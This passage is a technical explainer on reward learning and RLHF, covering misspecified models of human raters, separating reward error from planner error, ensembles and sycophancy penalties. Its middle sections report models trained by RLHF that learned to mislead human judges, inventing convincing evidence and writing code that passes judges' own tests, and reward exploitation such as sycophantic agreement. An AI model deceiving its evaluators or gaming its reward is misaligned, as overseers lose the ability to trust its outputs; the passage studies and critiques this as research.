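Hong and colleagues show that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the greatest squared distance between any two possible rewards. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The person behaves as the model assumes, except that when the reward parameter is close to zero, they are a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one in the data. If the interval is narrow enough, the KL divergence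 between the person and the model is negligible. But the observed choice is now overwhelming evidence for a parameter near zero, and a program whose model lacks the quirk will miss that evidence. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely, since the quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

The encouraging result requires, roughly, that an action which loses appeal as a reward parameter rises never regains it. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model, then

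$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $c$ is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. Because the left side is a squared distance, the divergence has to fall to a quarter to halve the guaranteed distance.

The bound can be very loose. For a person who is more short-sighted than the model, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to

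$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ the assumed and true discount factors. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, this comes to 360, which guarantees practically nothing. In the example of the delayed reward, the actual divergence is only about 0.5, but the inferred reward is still wrong by 2.55 out of 3.

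Experiments were more encouraging. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then inferred the pad's position from the policy's behaviour using a series of assumed player models, ranging from a near-optimal player to the imitation policy itself. The closer the assumed model was to the imitation policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

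This is a rare test with real human error, but it was easy because the reward had a single unknown number and the assumed models moved straight towards the right answer, which real attempts to model people may not do. People also improve with practice, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human errors treats a person's policy as fixed.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

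An imperfect planner is sometimes a better demonstrator than a perfect one. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and gave the program a correct model of each bias. In small random environments, each type of bias, at some strength, led to better reward inference than perfect rationality did, except for a distorted sense of gains and losses.

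A rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. In a simulated driving task, a program had to work out which of four rewards a driver had, where the rewards differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the gap between two cars under all four, so the program learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead also merged when speed mattered little, but went off the road to overtake when it mattered a lot. Observing this second driver reduced the program's uncertainty from 1.39 to 0.69, equivalent to narrowing four equally likely rewards down to two.

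The advantage depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the program assume Boltzmann rationality, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a myopic person takes a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the program concludes that they hardly value the larger one. In many cases, a program that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A program that assumed the wrong form of myopia also did better. All of these people were simulated with a single bias each, whereas a real person has several at once.

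### What raters believe about the agent

A similar problem arises when people compare recorded behaviour instead of demonstrating it, because they may judge an action by what they expect to happen next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that raters value each action as if the agent would afterwards behave as they imagine. Their model scores each clip this way, then uses a Bradley–Terry formula to calculate the probability that a rater prefers one clip to another.

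Suppose a self-driving car can take a safe road worth 0 or a cliff road worth 1 if it drives well and −1 if it doesn't. If the trained car will drive well only 40% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2 on average. A rater who expects perfect driving values the cliff road at 1 and prefers it. This rater has the right goals and understands the road, and is wrong only about how well the car will plan. The best label depends on how good the planner will be after training, and a label that suits an exact planner can lead an approximate one to worse choices.

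Dandekar and colleagues show that, for noise-free comparisons of single actions, such mistakes reduce true reward by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where δ is the largest gap between the rater's valuation of an action and the ideal valuation. If γ is 0.9 and δ is 0.5, the limit is 5 points.

An experiment tested the effect with simulated raters in a small grid that had a goal and a cliff. When the agent made no random moves, feedback from a rater who expected none led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for a rater who expected half the moves to be random. When half the moves really were random, the rater who expected none did worse than the accurate one, with a return of −8.45 against −7.36, because the agent learned to walk too close to the cliff. With 10% random moves, however, the rater who expected none did better than the accurate one.

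Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs. Before comparing clips of fast and cautious driving, some participants watched the car drive well and others watched it crash. Those who saw it crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who saw it drive well (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis also included only answers given with extreme confidence.

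Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, ran a randomised trial on beliefs about the environment. They asked 211 people to help plan a character's route past holes to a cookie, and told some that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. The participants never saw the character move, so they couldn't correct a false belief by watching.

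People who read that the ground was stable gave feedback that favoured more direct routes. The researchers attributed part of this shift to changed beliefs about slipping, about 0.6 standard deviations on maps that looked grassy and 0.3 on maps that looked icy. The instructions also had an effect that the measured beliefs didn't explain, and some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted.

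The effect through beliefs did not differ detectably between the three types of feedback (choosing a route, correcting one and stopping the character partway), so changing the type would probably not remove it. Shaheen and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the feedback, but they describe how one could go wrong. If people avoid a safe shortcut because they wrongly think it is dangerous, a program that assumes they know it is safe will infer that they like long routes. An exact planner using that inference would then take the long route every time.

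## Telling the two errors apart and correcting them

When a trained system behaves badly, the fault may lie in the reward, the planner or both. A developer can find out which by running a weak planner and a strong planner on both the biased reward and a corrected one. The starting policy, the prompts and the size of the reward model should stay the same in all four runs. To correct the reward, the developer can have the same pairs of answers relabelled by people with enough time and information to avoid the bias.

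### A crossed experiment

The table uses the three invented examples from earlier sections. The weak planner is best-of-4 and the strong one is best-of-256. The corrected reward scores every answer at its true value. Each cell gives the average true reward.

| Invented example | Weak planner, biased reward | Strong planner, biased reward | Weak planner, corrected reward | Strong planner, corrected reward |
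|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky question | −0.59 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A (rare flaw that scores highest) | 0.91 | −1.63 | 1.02 | 2.82 |
| B (common flattery, rare excellence) | −0.16 | 2.73 | 0.12 | 2.77 |

In the sky example, the error comes entirely from the reward. With the biased reward, more search makes the outcome worse, and correcting the reward fixes the problem with either planner.

Example A shows a hidden bias. Correcting the reward gains only 0.11 points with the weak planner but 4.45 points with the strong one. A developer who tested only the weak planner would conclude that the bias hardly matters.

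In example B, the main problem is planner error. The stronger planner gains 2.89 points with the biased reward and 2.65 with the corrected one, while correcting the reward gains at most 0.28.

Real results may fit none of these patterns. If the stronger planner lowers true reward even with the corrected reward, the correction has missed an error. If true reward barely differs between the planners, the developer should check the proxy reward. If the proxy reward hasn't risen either, the "strong" planner isn't stronger on this task.

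The experiment also needs enough data to measure how much the correction's benefit changes between planners. This change is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice that of a single cell. If the true reward of single answers has a standard deviation of 1 and each run supplies 400 answers, the standard error is 0.05 for each cell and 0.10 for the change in benefit. That is ample precision for example A but leaves little margin in example B, where the benefit changes by only 0.24 and somewhat noisier judging could obscure the change.

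### Matching planners on proxy reward and on KL

Suppose planners A and B use the same reward model and have each moved the policy by a KL divergence of 4. Planner A has gained 2.0 points of proxy reward and 1.2 of true reward, while planner B has gained 1.0 and 0.7. B has the smaller gap between proxy and true reward, 0.3 against 0.8, but this may be because it has optimised less, not because it exploits the reward model less. If B needed a divergence of 16 to gain 2.0 points of proxy reward, and its true gain was then 0.9 against A's 1.2, it would be the worse planner at equal proxy reward.

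This can happen because, as Gao and colleagues warned, a policy can increase its KL divergence through changes that don't affect its reward. Comparing planners at equal proxy reward avoids this problem.

Equal proxy reward is not a useful basis for comparing the biased reward with the corrected one, however, because the two are on different scales. KL divergence has the same meaning under both. It is also informative in itself, since Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward with less divergence. A developer should therefore report both comparisons.

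Checkpoints from a single training run can also mislead, since a policy partway through training may have a low score for its divergence only because training is unfinished. For this reason, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each strength of the KL penalty.

It is now possible to estimate how far a planner falls short at a given divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the largest possible gain in proxy reward from the starting policy's answers alone. The developer samples answers, weights each one by $e^{\beta r}$ and takes the weighted average of their proxy rewards. The largest gain is this average minus the ordinary average, and the divergence at which it occurs is

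$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \beta \times (\text{weighted average reward}) - \log(\text{average weight}).$$

In the sky example with β at 4, the weighted average is 0.32 and the ordinary average is 0.10, so no policy can gain more than 0.22 points at a divergence of 0.47. If a training run gained only 0.15 at that divergence, perhaps because it also changed the wording of its answers, the missing 0.07 would be planner error.

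In tests on summarisation and safety, about 1,000 samples per prompt were enough for the estimate. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every N up to 10,000, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well below it. A policy trained with PPO may therefore look harmless because it is still far from the outputs that the reward model scores highly. The limit applies only to proxy reward, so reaching it doesn't mean the policy is good.

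### Judges who share the bias

The experiment depends on someone measuring true reward. If the annotators who like agreement also judge the four runs of the sky example, they rate the runs with the biased reward 0.30 for the weak planner and 0.50 for the strong one, and they rate both runs with the corrected reward 0.00. The worst policy then gets the highest rating, and correcting the reward looks like a mistake.

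A gold reward model trained on human ratings can have the same fault. Gao and colleagues note that labellers may choose behaviour that only appears to match what they want, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared two automatic judges. One was a large reward model trained on the same human preferences as the reward models under test. The other was PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those preferences and was only instructed to pick the better answer. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimisation, which suggests that the judge trained on the same data overstated performance. But language models have their own biases, so a better judge for this experiment is one with information the raters lacked, such as the results of a full set of software tests.

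### Wen and colleagues' experiment and its critics

The best-known test of whether optimisation can make human judges worse is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code.

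For reading, the reward came from two reward models trained on human judgements, one from Chatbot Arena and one specific to the task. For programming, the reward was simulated. A pilot study found that people mostly checked code with a few simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

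The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Reliable labels or a full set of tests showed which answers were correct.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
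|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so they had not become lazier. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests.

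The researchers also ran part of the crossed experiment by training on correctness itself. Correctness improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, but the researchers did not vary the planner's strength.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the story, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

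They then gave full stories to both the policy and the Chatbot Arena reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but removed the story text, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but it probably doesn't explain the whole original pattern.

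The shortened stories left the planner unable to reach most correct answers, while the missing stories biased the reward toward persuasive wording. Chandna and colleagues introduced and removed the two errors together, so their runs can't separate the effects. Giving the full story to only the policy, and then to only the reward model, would separate them.

Wen and colleagues defend both choices as realistic in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that many developers shorten inputs to save computation, and that real raters don't have time to check a long text. The point about raters is fair, but it is harder to see why a developer would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

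The critics did not repeat the human study, test the task-specific reward or rerun the programming task, where training had cut off only about a third of the prompts. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original figures are good evidence that optimised answers can fool careful people, but weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such answers.

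### Ensembles

The right correction depends on the error. An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same answer, and it helps with errors that differ between its members. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining $k$ scores:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{uncertain}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

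Suppose four reward models give an answer 1 point and a fifth wrongly gives it 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the formula that penalises disagreement gives 0 when λ is 0.5. If all five models give another answer 1.5 points, it scores 1.5 by every rule, so only the mean favours the overrated answer.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model supplied the labels, and in some runs they reversed 25% of the labels at random. With best-of-N, the two cautious rules prevented overoptimisation up to 12,500 draws, with and without the noise. Averaging the five models' scores did not prevent it when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty of 0.01, but a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced performance considerably. The errors here were random noise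 and whatever the smaller models failed to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how ensembles handle human bias.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Their ensembles worked better when the members were pretrained separately. In summarisation with best-of-64, such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for an average single model. But some errors appeared in every member. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, the share of an assistant's answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and summaries doubled in length.

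Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. But the lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models probably made the same mistake when they scored answers unlike their training data. Reward models can therefore share an error that did not come from the raters.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if an ensemble's $n$ members are independent draws from the same training process, the true reward of the policy trained on their mean approaches that of the policy trained on the *expected* reward model, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Adding members therefore does not remove bias in the expected model. In the sky example, a larger ensemble would only estimate the half-point lead for agreement more exactly, and the members' disagreement would not reveal the bias.

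Ensembles might also reduce planner error. Razin and colleagues suggest that when one reward model gives nearly equal scores to all of the policy's answers, other models in the ensemble may give those answers more distinct scores and speed up training, but they did not test this.

### A penalty on a known bias

If the developer knows which behaviour the raters overrate, a direct penalty is possible. Shapira and colleagues subtract an amount λ from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false claim. Their Theorem 6 gives the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting rate on a given prompt:

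$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting policy's agreeing and correcting answers. They prove that, of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the one this penalty produces is the closest in KL divergence to the policy without a penalty.

In the sky example with β at 4, $m_1$ is $e^2$, or 7.39, and $m_0$ is 1, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty removes only the amplification, so agreement falls from 65% to the original 20%. Subtracting the full bias of 1.5 points would bring agreement below 1%.

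The right penalty also depends on the planner, so a developer who changes the planner must recalculate it. Suppose correcting answers all score 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 2. No penalty is needed with β at 1, but with β at 4 the penalty must be 0.93. If the developer uses that penalised reward for best-of-N, the agreeing answers that scored 2 still score 1.07 and beat every correction. If each sampled answer has a 20% chance of agreeing, best-of-16 selects an agreeing answer 28% of the time and best-of-64 does so 73% of the time.

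The method also needs a detector that recognises when a user's claim is false and when an answer endorses it. Without the check on the claim, the penalty would also apply to agreement with users who are right. If the detector misses one in ten agreeing answers in the sky example and the penalty stays at 0.5, agreement rises to 29% when β is 4 and to 80% when β is 10, because the planner shifts toward the answers the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn of this kind of exploitation, and add that neutral wording is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement.

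A detector that works in one setting may fail in another. One method, which uses a model's internal activations, had almost perfectly detected planted flaws in code. When Wen and colleagues tried it on incorrect programs written by their own trained model, it did little better than guessing.

For practical use, Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim. It keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts. They did not test their formula in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who had earlier reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement score.

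### Fresh labels on the optimised policy's answers

Collecting new labels after optimisation helps when the reward model wrongly scores answers that were rare in its original data. In example A, 1,000 answers from the starting policy contain about ten with the flaw, while 1,000 from best-of-256 contain about 920. If people can recognise the flaw, the reward model can learn it from far more labelled examples.

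Labels on the policy's own answers can speed up training as well. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs of answers from the policy and another only on pairs from other models. The first model ranked the policy's answers correctly 66.0% of the time, against 58.7% for the second, and its scores had twice the variance. The first model was less accurate on other models' answers (63.0% against 76.2%), so a general benchmark would have ranked the second higher, even though it was the worse choice for training this policy.

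Repeated rounds of relabelling and training have diminishing returns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated several rounds with a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the initial policy was the most robust approach, though it left the optimiser less flexibility. Restarting presumably discards behaviour the policy learned from earlier, worse reward models.

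The gold model's labels were right by definition, but real raters may be wrong again. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, people approved 41 to 47% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65 to 70% after it. If they had labelled the trained model's answers for a new round, those labels would probably have been worse than the original ones. New labels correct a shared bias only if the conditions of judging also change, such as the time allowed or the evidence available.

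### Which error to correct first

A good correction can look useless under a weak planner. In example A, the correction's benefit is forty times as large with 256 draws as with four, because a planner with four draws rarely finds the flaw that the correction targets.

Gradient training can also hide the benefit of a correction, particularly a partial one. In the sky example, suppose better instructions reduce the raters' bias from 1.5 points to 0.9. The correcting answer now leads by 0.1 points, whereas the agreeing answer used to lead by 0.5. Training now moves the policy in the right direction, but at first only a fifth as fast as it moved the wrong way before. After a short run, the developer would see little improvement over the starting policy and might abandon the correction. Longer training or a weaker KL penalty would make the improvement visible.

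Strengthening the planner first is risky when the bias is unknown. In example A, increasing the number of draws from four to 256 lowers true reward by 2.54 points if the planner uses the biased reward, but raises it by 1.80 if it uses the corrected one. Until a correction is ready, early stopping, hedged selection or a short horizon can limit the damage, though each makes the bias harder to see. The developer can still run the strong planner offline and have independent judges examine what it finds. In example B, that test would show that the strong planner is already safe to use, because its average true reward is 2.73 with the biased reward, close to the 2.77 it would reach with the corrected one.
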